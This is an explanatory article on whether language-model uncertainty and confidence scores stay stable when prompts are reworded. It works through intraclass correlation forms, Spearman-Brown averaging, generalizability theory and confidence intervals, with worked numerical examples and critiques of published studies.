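# Prompt perturbation tests and intraclass correlation as checks on language-model uncertainty scores

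## Uncertainty scores, reliability and validity

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing among them. It will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. Researchers therefore attach an uncertainty score to an answer, a number that they take as a measure of how unsure the model is. A confidence score is the same measure reversed, so that a high value means the model is sure. Developers use these scores to decide which answers a person should check and which to pass to a stronger model. Researchers can test whether a score is stable in two ways. In a prompt perturbation test, they reword the prompt without changing its meaning and see whether the score changes. The intraclass correlation (ICC), calculated from repeated measurements, is the share of the score's variance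 that comes from stable differences between questions.

A case in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows why these checks are useful. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters was asked which element has the symbol Ti and a name from Greek mythology, and how confident it was in its answer. The instruction around the question was worded in ten equivalent ways, along the lines of "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The model gave an equivalent answer each time, but it put its confidence at 1.00 for five of the wordings and 0.00 for the other five. It is unclear which value, if either, reflects the model's uncertainty, and the model never gave the average, 0.5. Some doubt might be reasonable, since the question wrongly calls 22 the element's atomic weight (it is the atomic number), but that error was present under every wording. The case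 is extreme. Averaged over models and datasets, stated confidence varied across this kind of rewording with a standard deviation of only about 0.01.

### How the scores are obtained

Stated confidence is a value that the model writes out when asked. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use a prompt that requests a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asks for confidence after the model has answered, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Other researchers let the model pick a phrase, which they then convert to a number. They have to choose the numbers, and their choices differ. "Unlikely" stands for 0.3 to 0.4 in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) and for 0.2 on Xia and colleagues' scale.

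Token probability scores an answer using the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, rather than the confidence the model reports. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. Their product is 0.54, but products shrink as answers get longer, so Kim and Kang take the geometric mean, here about 0.73. The score depends on the prompt as well as the answer's wording. For the same set of answers, Kim and Kang's mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Token entropy is a related measure of how widely the probability is spread over the candidate tokens. It is zero when a single token has all the probability.

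To compute the score known as P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probabilities it assigns to those two words. If "True" gets 0.60 and "False" gets 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

Semantic entropy requires several sampled answers to one question. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the score is the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the probability. If ten samples fall into groups of seven, two and one, and each sample counts equally, the entropy is 0.80 (with natural logarithms); if all ten agree, it is zero. If the second model wrongly splits the group of seven into four and three, the entropy rises to 1.28, although the first model's answers are the same. A simpler score is the share of samples that agree.

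Probes are small classifiers, often linear, that researchers train to predict correctness from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output. The activations a probe uses determine what it can detect. For example, Xia and colleagues test a probe called P(IK) that uses the activations at the last token of the question, before there is any answer, so it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

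These methods can disagree badly about a single answer. In the titanium case, under the first wording, stated confidence was 1.00, the token score 0.99 and P(True) 0.08. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used one model and one dataset to compare the tenth of questions that each method ranked as most uncertain. For semantic entropy and P(True), the overlap was 0.080, measured as the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The two lists therefore shared about 15 percent of their questions, compared with 10 percent expected for lists drawn at random. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, conclude from their own small comparison that such methods are not interchangeable measurements of one hidden quantity. So finding that one score is stable does not show that the others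 are.

### Four properties of a score

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. With good calibration, about eighty of a hundred answers at 0.8 confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) traces both ideas to research on how people judge their own performance, where discrimination is called metacognitive sensitivity.

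In an example with five answers, three are correct, with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with confidence 0.7 and 0.3. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by bin size. With all five answers in one bin, the ECE is 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here it is 0.158. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

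A score can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving all five values leaves AUROC at 0.83 but raises the calibration error from 0.06 to 0.27. Conversely, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a score which always equals the model's overall accuracy has a calibration error of exactly zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, because it is the same for every question.

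Reliability is the degree to which a measurement would stay the same across different runs or wordings. An uncertainty score is reliable if it gives three questions 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 today and 0.89, 0.61 and 0.30 tomorrow, but not if tomorrow's values are 0.40, 0.85 and 0.60. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, distinguishes reliability from accuracy with the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate.

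Validity is how far a measurement captures what people say it measures. If a confidence score were the number of letters in an answer divided by twenty, "titanium" would get 0.40 every time, however the prompt was worded. The score would be perfectly reliable, but it would not measure confidence. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, treats validity as an argument from accumulated evidence for one interpretation of a score. Lin also discusses a stricter, causal account, in which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. This standard is hard for stated confidence to meet. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that cues of attitude in a prompt raised stated confidence while weakening its association with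 the model's internal probabilities. If those probabilities reflect how sure the model was, the rise in stated confidence does not appear to come from a change in how sure it was.

### Three causes of variation

Suppose a model's confidence in its answer to a question is 0.70. Running the same prompt again gives 0.74, an equivalent wording gives 0.60, and a different question gives 0.20. The change to 0.74 is repeat noise, which arises because models usually sample their tokens at random from a probability distribution. The change to 0.60 may come from the wording, but with one run per wording it could also be partly repeat noise. Users want changes like the drop to 0.20, because a score that did not vary between questions would not help them choose which answers to check.

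Psychologists encountered the first two problems long ago with questionnaires. Test-retest reliability is the stability of scores when the same person retakes a test, which corresponds to running one prompt repeatedly. Parallel-forms reliability is the consistency of scores across different versions of a test meant to measure the same thing, which corresponds to using several prompt variants. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, requires evidence of both whenever a study is about the model itself.

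*Look It Up* (2025) includes a small parallel-forms check in which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave confidence scores for 100 queries under two equivalent instructions. The correlations were fairly high, between 0.84 and 0.88, but they would be just as high if one instruction had added 0.1 to every score. Without repeated runs of each instruction, it is also impossible to know how much of the remaining disagreement the wording caused.

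*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, separately counts the decisions that changed when the same request was repeated and those that changed when the researchers paraphrased the grading instructions. GPT-5.4 changed 5 of 96 decisions under repetition and 1 of 48 under paraphrasing. A judge called JEV 1.13 changed 0 of 96 and 4 of 48. The numbers are small and concern decisions rather than uncertainty scores, but someone who had tested only paraphrases would have attributed every change to the wording, even though GPT-5.4 also changed decisions when the wording stayed the same.

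A result from Matta and colleagues needs the same caution, because much of what looks like sensitivity to wording may be repeat noise. One of their scores, the share of sixteen sampled answers that agree in meaning, changed by 0.163 on average between two paraphrases of a question. But if the underlying rate of agreement is one half, two batches of sixteen samples from an unchanged prompt will differ by about 0.14 on average by chance (less when the rate is near zero or one). Matta and colleagues themselves attribute the change to the separate sampling for each prompt.

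### Why there is no true value to check against

Researchers can check a thermometer in melting ice, whose temperature is known, but they have no comparable reference for a language model's uncertainty. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) treats a model's confidence as a latent quantity, which researchers can't observe directly, and the various scores as signals of it. Matta and colleagues distinguish the model's degree of belief from how often it generates each answer, which researchers can observe. Methods based on sampling usually rely on the unstated assumption that the two match. Using the model's stated confidence avoids this assumption, but requires assuming that the model can report its own state accurately.

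Researchers usually use the correctness of answers as a proxy when they check uncertainty scores. A single answer's correctness is little help in judging its score, because an answer that is correct at 0.8 would be just as correct at 0.6. Researchers can compare confidence with accuracy only over many answers, and the result depends on which questions are included. The correctness labels can also be wrong. Meyer and colleagues hand-checked every answer that automatic scoring had marked wrong on 100 trivia questions, and found that 4 of 14 for one model and 3 of 12 for the other were correct. Mislabeled answers with high confidence had looked the same as overconfident errors.

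Chen and colleagues build a broader criticism on this gap. They argue that mainstream uncertainty quantification for language models is unsupervised clustering, meaning that it sorts outputs into groups without outside information about which group is right. Semantic entropy fits this description well because it groups answers and measures how concentrated they are. A model that repeats the same false answer every time therefore gets the lowest possible uncertainty. Chen and colleagues extend the claim to P(True), citing a plot in which a model's internal states separate according to their P(True) value. This extension is weaker because the score is computed from those states, so some separation is expected whether or not clustering is a good name for the process. They also concede that the mechanism differs. Their claim does not cover token entropy or probes trained on correctness labels.

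The paper considers the objection that uncertainty measures belief, not truth, so a model with a firm false belief should get a high confidence score. It replies that such a score is useless as a safeguard. That may be right about deployment, but it does not settle what the score measures, and a researcher studying the model's internal state could reasonably want the score the paper rejects. The point about missing ground truth holds either way.

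Reliability checks are appealing because they require only repeated runs and prompt variants, with no answer key and no access to the model's true uncertainty. Xia and colleagues recommend their stability measures for ambiguous questions and for questions whose answers change over time, where correctness labels are hard to get. But because these checks don't measure correctness, they cannot detect a mistake that stays the same across runs and prompts.

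Stability does not prove validity. The letter count is stable, and one trained classifier in the titanium case returned 0.61 under all ten wordings. Studies that compare stability with correctness also find stable scores on wrong answers.

An unstable score can still contain signal. Of the three scores that Matta and colleagues tested, the agreement score moved by 0.163 between paraphrases but was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.559 for stated confidence and 0.596 for P(True). Stated confidence and P(True) were steadier largely because they stayed near certainty whatever the question. Taking four times as many samples halves the repeat noise in a score like the agreement score. Running the same prompt more often does not reduce a shift caused by its wording.

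## How the intraclass correlation is calculated

To calculate an ICC, researchers score every item under every prompt variant and put the scores in a table with one row per item and one column per variant. The table below shows invented values for a model's stated confidence, in percent, for four items under three variants.

| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
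| Item 1 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Item 2 | 60 | 68 | 82 | 70 |
| Item 3 | 70 | 82 | 88 | 80 |
| Item 4 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Variant mean | 65 | 75 | 85 | 75 |

### The variance model

The usual model treats each score as a sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + item effect + variant effect + remainder

The item effect is an item's mean minus the overall mean, and the variant effect is a variant's mean minus the overall mean. The remainder is the part of a score left after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. For example, item 2 has a score of 82 under variant 3. The overall mean is 75, item 2's mean is 5 below it, and variant 3's mean is 10 above it. Together these give 80, so the remainder is 2.

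When each prompt runs only once per item, the remainder mixes repeat noise with interaction, in which a variant raises one item's score more than another's. Only repeated runs of the same prompt can separate the two. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, merge them into one noise term because the ICC formulas are the same either way.

If the effects are independent of one another, their variances add up to the variance of the scores. The ICC is then

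ICC = item variance / (item variance + variant variance + remainder variance)

The ratio is also a correlation, hence the name. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, define the ICC as the correlation between two measurements of the same target. They had in mind human judges who each rate a set of targets. For uncertainty scores, items replace the targets and prompt variants replace the judges.

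### From mean squares to coefficients

Researchers have to estimate the three variances from the table. The standard method, analysis of variance, starts with a mean square for each source of variation. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary. With n items and k variants, the mean squares in the example are as follows.

- Items (MSI): k times the sum of the squared item effects, divided by n − 1. This is 3 × (15² + 5² + 5² + 15²) / 3 = 500.
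- Variants (MSV): n times the sum of the squared variant effects, divided by k − 1. This is 4 × (10² + 0² + 10²) / 2 = 400.
- Remainder (MSE): the sum of the squared remainders, divided by (n − 1)(k − 1). Four of the twelve remainders are 2 or −2 and the others are zero, so this is 16 / 6 = 2.67.

The next step is to estimate each source's variance from the mean squares. Noise would make the item means differ a little even if the items were all alike, so MSI on average equals k times the item variance plus the remainder variance. Subtracting MSE from MSI and dividing by k gives an estimated item variance of (500 − 2.67) / 3 = 165.8. In the same way, the variant variance is (400 − 2.67) / 4 = 99.3. The remainder variance is MSE itself.

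The agreement form of the ICC counts the variant variance as error. Its value is 165.8 / (165.8 + 99.3 + 2.67) = 0.62. The consistency form leaves the variant variance out of the denominator, so its value is 165.8 / (165.8 + 2.67) = 0.98. In terms of mean squares, the formulas are

ICC(A,1) = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (k − 1) MSE + (k/n)(MSV − MSE))

ICC(C,1) = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (k − 1) MSE)

There is also a one-way form, which makes no attempt to separate the variants from the remainder. It pools all the variation inside each row into one mean square, MSW, which here is (800 + 16) / 8 = 102. The formula is

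ICC(1,1) = (MSI − MSW) / (MSI + (k − 1) MSW)

and the value is 398 / 704 = 0.57.

Shrout and Fleiss number the forms of the intraclass correlation. McGraw and Wong (1996), in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, use the letters A for agreement and C for consistency, which are easier to remember. In both systems, a 1 at the end means the coefficient describes a single score, not an average of several.

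| Form | Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | What counts as error | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | All variation within an item | 0.57 |
| Agreement | ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | Variant shifts and remainder | 0.62 |
| Consistency | ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | Remainder only | 0.98 |

The forms can also differ widely on other data. In Shrout and Fleiss's example of six targets and four judges, the one-way form is 0.17, the agreement form 0.29 and the consistency form 0.71. Estimates can be negative if the items differ less than expected from noise alone. Liljequist and colleagues regard a negative one-way value as simply an unlucky estimate, most likely when there are few subjects.

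### Which form suits which question

Suppose a system accepts any answer with a confidence of 80 or more and sends the rest to a person. It accepts only item 4 under variant 1, items 3 and 4 under variant 2, and items 2, 3 and 4 under variant 3. The consistency value of 0.98 is close to perfect, yet for half of the items, whether a person checks the answer depends on the wording of the prompt. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2022), in *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, recommend the agreement form whenever people compare scores with a fixed criterion, such as the pass mark of a test. A confidence threshold is such a criterion, so the agreement value of 0.62 is the relevant one here.

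Consistency is the better choice when only the order of the items matters. All three variants rank the four items the same, so a team that always checks the least confident answer will check item 1 whichever variant it uses. This works only if all the scores in the ranking come from the same variant. If item 2's score of 82 comes from variant 3 and item 4's score of 80 comes from variant 1, item 2 ranks higher, although item 4 is about 20 points ahead when both are scored with the same variant. Ten Hove and colleagues show that when items are not all scored with the same variants, part of the variant variance must be added back to the error. That part grows as the items share fewer variants, and when they share none, consistency and agreement are identical.

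Shrout and Fleiss defend treating consistency as a kind of reliability, although they report that John Bartko wanted to reserve the word for agreement between raters. Their example is a single judge who does all the ratings in a study. If that judge is always two points too harsh, the ratings will correlate with other variables exactly as they would without the harshness, so counting it as error would understate their usefulness. A team that has permanently settled on one prompt is in much the same position. It can ignore the shifts between variants if it also chose its threshold using that prompt. A threshold tuned on variant 1 would be much too lenient for variant 3.

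The one-way form suits studies in which each item has its own set of variants, because a variant's shift then can't be separated from the remainder. It also suits repeated runs of one unchanged prompt, where only the order distinguishes one run from another. On a full table like the one above, it tends to be too low, and Liljequist and colleagues call it misleading if systematic shifts are present. They recommend calculating all three forms. If the values nearly match, there is little sign of a shift. If consistency is clearly above agreement, a shift is present and the researcher should report both. A significance test comparing MSV with MSE can support this conclusion. In the example the ratio is 150, and anything above 5.14 would be significant at the 5 percent level.

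Researchers also have to decide whether the variants are a sample from a larger population (random) or the only ones of interest (fixed). *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) gives the same formulas in both cases, but the choice affects how far the result generalises. Ten Hove and colleagues think that researchers should rarely, if ever, treat raters as fixed, since a study seldom includes all possible raters. The argument seems at least as strong for prompts, because three wordings never exhaust the ways of putting a question. But variants that a researcher happened to think of are a convenience sample, even when the analysis treats them as random, and Ten Hove and colleagues warn that such samples may not represent the population of interest.

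Published papers sometimes mix these choices up. Shrout and Fleiss paired agreement with random judges and consistency with fixed ones, so readers can easily mistake the number 3 for a label for any model with fixed judges. *Annual noise exposure among Malaysian young adults*, a questionnaire study, describes its coefficient as measuring absolute agreement but labels it ICC3, which is the consistency form in Shrout and Fleiss's numbering. It is unclear which form the study calculated, and in the four-item example the two forms give 0.62 and 0.98. Koo and Li's table also has an error in the one-way formula, printing k + 1 where Shrout and Fleiss have k − 1. Anyone who copied it would get 0.44 for the example instead of 0.57.

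The consistency form of the ICC is unchanged when every score under one variant moves up or down by the same amount, but it can change when the scale is stretched. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), which uses both forms to compare language models with human experts as judges of counselling replies, wrongly describes the consistency form as insensitive to "affine shifts", a term that covers both kinds of change. If three items get 20, 30 and 40 under one variant and 40, 60 and 80 under another, ICC(C,1) is 0.80 and ICC(A,1) is 0.29. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 1.00 despite the stretching, which is one reason to prefer an ICC for checking stability.

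### Averages and the Spearman-Brown formula

If a single score is too unreliable, a researcher can average the scores from several variants. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps. Write T for the item variance and E for the error variance of a single score, so that the reliability of a single score is ρ = T / (T + E). Averaging over m variants leaves T as it was, since an item's own level is the same in every score. If the errors are independent, their variance shrinks to E/m. The reliability of the average is therefore

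T / (T + E/m) = mT / (mT + E)

Dividing the top and bottom by T + E turns the numerator into mρ. The denominator becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρ, because mT + E is the same as (T + E) + (m − 1)T. This gives

reliability of the average = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For the four items, ρ for agreement is 0.62 and m is 3, so the average of the three variants has a reliability of 1.86 / 2.24 = 0.83. Solving the formula for m gives 5.5 for a reliability of 0.90, so reaching that target would take six variants.

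The assumption of independent errors matters a good deal here, because an inflation that all the variants share does not average out.

The 0.83 measures how well the average over three variants would agree with the average over three other variants from the same population. A system that runs one prompt per question never computes such an average, so its scores have a reliability of 0.62. Reporting 0.83 for that system would overstate its reliability, because it would need three runs per question to reach that figure.

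Shrout and Fleiss found this problem in a 1972 study of interpersonal warmth, in which 30 observers rated 15 people. The study reported a reliability of 0.90, which was correct for the mean of all 30 ratings. But its author applied her findings to single observers, for whom the reliability was below 0.30 (about 0.23 by the Spearman-Brown formula). Shrout and Fleiss advise reporting both figures in such cases. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, a paper on listeners' ratings of recorded speech, reports both, with 0.75 for one rater and 0.99 for the average.

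Researchers can also average scores before they calculate the ICC, and the label does not show this. Badawi and colleagues first average each judge's ratings over the conversations to reduce noise. They label their coefficients ICC(C,1) and ICC(A,1), where the 1 correctly refers to one judge. But each score in the formula is already a mean over up to 1,000 conversations, so the coefficients do not measure how closely the judges agree about a single reply. Similarly, if an uncertainty study averaged ten runs of each prompt before calculating the ICC, the result would apply to ten-run averages, whatever its label.

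### Several sources of error at once

In the table of items and variants, the researcher deliberately varies only one source of error. A study may also vary the run, the sampling temperature or the model that groups the answers. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, extends the variance model to any number of such sources, called facets. Each facet and each interaction between facets has its own variance. Researchers estimate these variances in a generalizability study, then use them in a decision study to predict how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of variants or runs.

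With a variants and b runs of each variant, the agreement coefficient for the average score of an item is

item variance / (item variance + variant variance/a + interaction variance/a + repeat noise/(ab))

Suppose a generalizability study estimates the item variance at 100, the variant variance at 20, the interaction at 10 and the repeat noise at 30. A single run of a single variant then has a reliability of 100 / 160 = 0.63. With ten runs per item, the reliability depends heavily on how the researcher divides them among variants. Ten runs of one variant give 0.75, five variants with two runs each give 0.92, and ten variants with one run each give 0.94. Even an unlimited number of runs of one variant could not raise the reliability above 0.77.

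Which differences count as error depends on what the researcher wants to tell apart. Stanford AIMS Lab applies the theory to benchmarks, which are meant to compare models. Its basic reliability coefficient therefore counts differences between models as signal and differences in difficulty between items as error. For an uncertainty score, the differences between items are the signal, so a benchmark's high reliability does not show that an uncertainty score measured on the same questions is reliable.

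### Bands and confidence intervals

Many papers translate the ICC into words using the bands that Koo and Li recommend: below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. Koo and Li wrote for clinicians, in a journal of chiropractic medicine, and their examples are measurements such as the curvature of a patient's spine. They offer the bands as a rule of thumb for studies with at least 30 varied subjects and at least three raters, and they say that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist. (The variety matters because the ICC also depends on how widely the items are spread.)

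The bands are not specific to language models and don't account for the consequences of a wrong decision. Liljequist and colleagues say that whether a value is good enough should depend on the intended use, which seems right. The bands also don't settle which form of the intraclass correlation to use. The four-item table is "excellent" for consistency but "moderate" for agreement. Authors do not always apply the same bands. For example, the paper on Bangla speech credits Koo and Li with a different scale, on which "excellent" starts at 0.75.

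Koo and Li also tell readers to judge reliability by the 95 percent confidence interval rather than the estimate. An ICC is calculated from a limited sample of items and variants, and another sample would have given a different value. The interval is calculated so that, over many such studies, 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. In one of Koo and Li's examples, the estimate is 0.932, which would be "excellent" on its own, but the interval runs from 0.879 to 0.965, so they call the reliability "good to excellent".

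Liu, Hong and Tong (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give an approximate formula that requires only the ICC (r), the number of items (n) and the number of measurements per item (k). It uses the one-way model. The first step is to transform the ICC:

z = ½ ln[(1 + (k − 1)r) / (1 − r)]

For k above 2, the variance of z is about k / (2(k − 1)(n − 2)). To get a 95% confidence interval, the researcher adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from z, then converts both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + k − 1). For an ICC of 0.80 from 30 items and three variants, z is 1.28 and its standard error is 0.164. The interval for z runs from 0.96 to 1.60, which converts to an ICC between 0.66 and 0.89. An ICC of 0.80 from a study that just meets Koo and Li's minimum size is therefore still consistent with only moderate reliability.

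Many researchers don't calculate confidence intervals for the ICC. Liu and colleagues reviewed brain-imaging papers that reported ICCs for repeated measurements, and recalculated the intervals where they could. By their count, the conclusions were clearly valid in only two of eleven articles, and two others had no clearly valid conclusions. They also warn against the common error of assuming that two ICCs don't differ significantly whenever their intervals overlap. Badawi and colleagues did calculate intervals, by resampling the nine models available for each judge. The widths ranged from 0.142 to 0.790, and the widest interval covers most of the scale.

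The four-item table is far too small for a real study. Its interval, calculated with Shrout and Fleiss's formulas, runs from 0.90 to above 0.99 for consistency but from about 0.04 to 0.96 for agreement. Shrout and Fleiss advise using the lower end of the interval to plan the number of measurements. For agreement, a reliability of 0.90 would then take more than 200 variants instead of six, so the table is not a sound basis for planning.

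To estimate the agreement coefficient more precisely, the researcher needs more variants, not more items. The agreement form depends on the variant variance, which is estimated from only three variant means. If variant effects follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval for the variance of 99.3 runs from about 27 to 3,900. Values near the top are impossible on a scale from 0 to 100, so the normal distribution is a rough assumption here. Taken at face value, the interval means that the agreement coefficient could lie between 0.04 and 0.85, even if the researcher had measured thousands of items and knew the item variance exactly.

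## What theory and simulation show about misleading coefficients

An ICC compares the noise in a score with the differences between items, so it can change with the choice of items even when the noise stays the same. Suppose rewording a prompt makes a model's stated confidence vary with a standard deviation of 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If the items' underlying confidence levels have a standard deviation of 10 points, the ICC is 10² / (10² + 2²) = 0.96. If they have a standard deviation of 1 point, it is 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.20. On Koo and Li's bands, the first value is "excellent" and the second is "poor", even though the noise from rewording is the same.

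The standard error of measurement, the square root of the error variance, does not have this problem as long as the noise is about the same for all items. It is 2 points in both cases. Readers can calculate it from a published ICC and the standard deviation of the individual scores, as SD × √(1 − ICC). It is more useful than the ICC to a team that accepts answers with a confidence of 80 or more, because the team can use it to see which scores are close enough to 80 for a rewording to move them across that threshold. The ICC is still needed to judge whether 2 points is large compared with the differences between questions.

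### How the choice of items moves the coefficient

Psychologists call this effect range restriction. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) studies it in language models that mark answers against a checklist. The paper uses KR-20, the Kuder-Richardson formula for yes-or-no verdicts. This coefficient is essentially the consistency ICC for an average, with checklist points in the columns where a perturbation study would have prompt variants.

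In Zhu's simulation, a judge marks 210 answers on ten points each. Each answer has its own probability of containing a point, drawn from a range of width s centred on one half. A wider range makes the answers differ more in quality. The judge gets each verdict wrong with probability e. The table gives the mean KR-20 over 60 repetitions.

| Spread of the answers (s) | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
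|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

This pattern follows from the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, which is s²(1 − 2e)² / 3. The Spearman-Brown formula converts that correlation into KR-20 for ten verdicts. KR-20 therefore depends only on the product s(1 − 2e), so a wider spread of answers can make up for a less accurate judge. For example, the product is 0.48 both when s is 0.6 and e is 10 percent and when s is 0.8 and e is 20 percent. The simulated coefficients are 0.45 and 0.46, although the second judge makes twice as many errors.

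Zhu also had a real model, Claude Haiku 4.5, mark 210 short science answers that Zhu had assembled from known points, so the correct verdicts were certain. Haiku's output was usable for 180 answers. It got 4.72 percent of the verdicts wrong, nearly always by accepting a point that the answer did not contain. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so treating KR-20 as the judge's reliability would give Haiku and an error-free judge the same value, 0.52.

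The near-perfect match is partly luck. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to 0.470 on average. But Haiku's errors clustered within answers, and repeatedly scoring the same answers too high adds to the differences between answers, which KR-20 counts as signal. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the two coefficients is wide, from −0.073 to 0.074, because the 180 answers belong to only 13 questions.

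Zhu recommends calculating every reliability coefficient a second time on the correct verdicts. This is impossible for an uncertainty score, which has no correct values. Zhu also recommends reporting the spread of the items beside the coefficient. That advice applies to uncertainty scores too, even when a study varies the prompt. Zhu criticises a paper by Junhyuk Choi and colleagues that varied the prompt but then took a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model could not serve as a judge. A set of more similar answers would lower that reliability for any model.

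Test theory also has statistics for tests with a pass mark, and these seem suitable for a confidence threshold. Two of them are easy to mistake for the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of five points, Haiku made the correct decision for 93 percent of the answers. The dependability index was only 0.60, because it is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a share of decisions. The Livingston-Lewis accuracy was 0.81 for Haiku and 0.78 for the error-free verdicts. It is calculated as if the ten points were a sample from a longer checklist, and it counts the resulting sampling variation as error.

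### Constant and nearly constant scores

If a model states a confidence of 0.99 for every question under every wording, the item variance and the error variance are both zero, so the ICC is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. When a score is almost constant, one different value can determine the ICC. Suppose ten items all get 0.99 in two runs, except that one item gets 0.95 in the second run. The one-way ICC is 0, but it would be 1 if that item got 0.95 in both runs.

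Some models give nearly constant scores. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) had three small models judge whether students had met a criterion in conversations about mathematics and give the probability that each judgment was correct. Over 2,100 decisions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three different confidence values, with a mean of about 0.99. Burleigh ran each model once per decision, so the ICC can't be calculated, but the published variances can be used to estimate how a given amount of noise would affect it. The last column of the table assumes noise of 2 points for all three models.

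| Model | Distinct values | Standard deviation (points) | AUROC | ICC if the noise were 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 6.6 | 0.857 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 36 | 7.5 | 0.757 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 2.2 | 0.678 | 0.20 |

A low ICC for Flash-Lite would therefore not mean that its confidence was noisier than that of the other two models. The lack of spread is still a practical problem. Burleigh wanted to pass low-confidence decisions to a larger model, but with Flash-Lite no threshold brought the combined system close to the larger model's accuracy. With the other two models, the combined system had no detectable loss of accuracy. Flash-Lite's confidence did carry some information. Its mean was 0.994 where three human markers agreed and 0.980 where they were split, and its AUROC was above chance.

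The same problem appears in the measured coefficients for a risk rating in *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026). The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how serious the harm would be if a treatment plan turned out to be wrong. Using the same prompt and a temperature of zero, it rated 57 plans twice each, with three plans for each of 19 fictional rheumatology cases. The two ratings were identical for 88 percent of the plans, but the agreement ICC was 0.16. The judge's ratings of whether the plans followed medical guidelines were identical for fewer plans, 84 percent, but had an ICC of 0.83.

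The difference comes from how concentrated the risk ratings were, with the judge rating 52 of the 57 plans high-risk. If that count is for one of the runs and no plan got the lowest rating, the published figures fit only one pattern, in which the judge rated 49 plans high both times, one plan medium both times, and the other seven differently in the two runs. If each run had assigned its high and medium ratings to plans at random, in the same numbers, the two runs would have matched on about 85 percent of the plans, so the observed 88 percent is hardly better than chance.

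Tempest-Walters attributes the low coefficient to this concentration, an effect known as the Cicchetti-Feinstein paradox, and proposes relying on the observed agreement instead. The explanation is right, but the proposal seems doubtful, because a judge that called every plan high-risk would reach 100 percent agreement. The low ICC is also informative. In the pattern above, the judge rated eight plans medium at least once but repeated that rating for only one of them, so its distinctions within this set were mostly noise. We won't know whether it can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones until it rates a set that contains both.

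### High coefficients for the wrong quantity

A confidence score that depended only on the length of the question would have an ICC of 1 if the researcher reworded only the instructions, because the question would stay the same. If the researcher also paraphrased the questions, and length had a standard deviation of 10 words between questions and 2 words between paraphrases of the same question, the ICC would be 0.96, as in the first example of this section. Like the letter count described earlier, this score would be reliable but not valid, though it might predict errors slightly if longer questions were harder.

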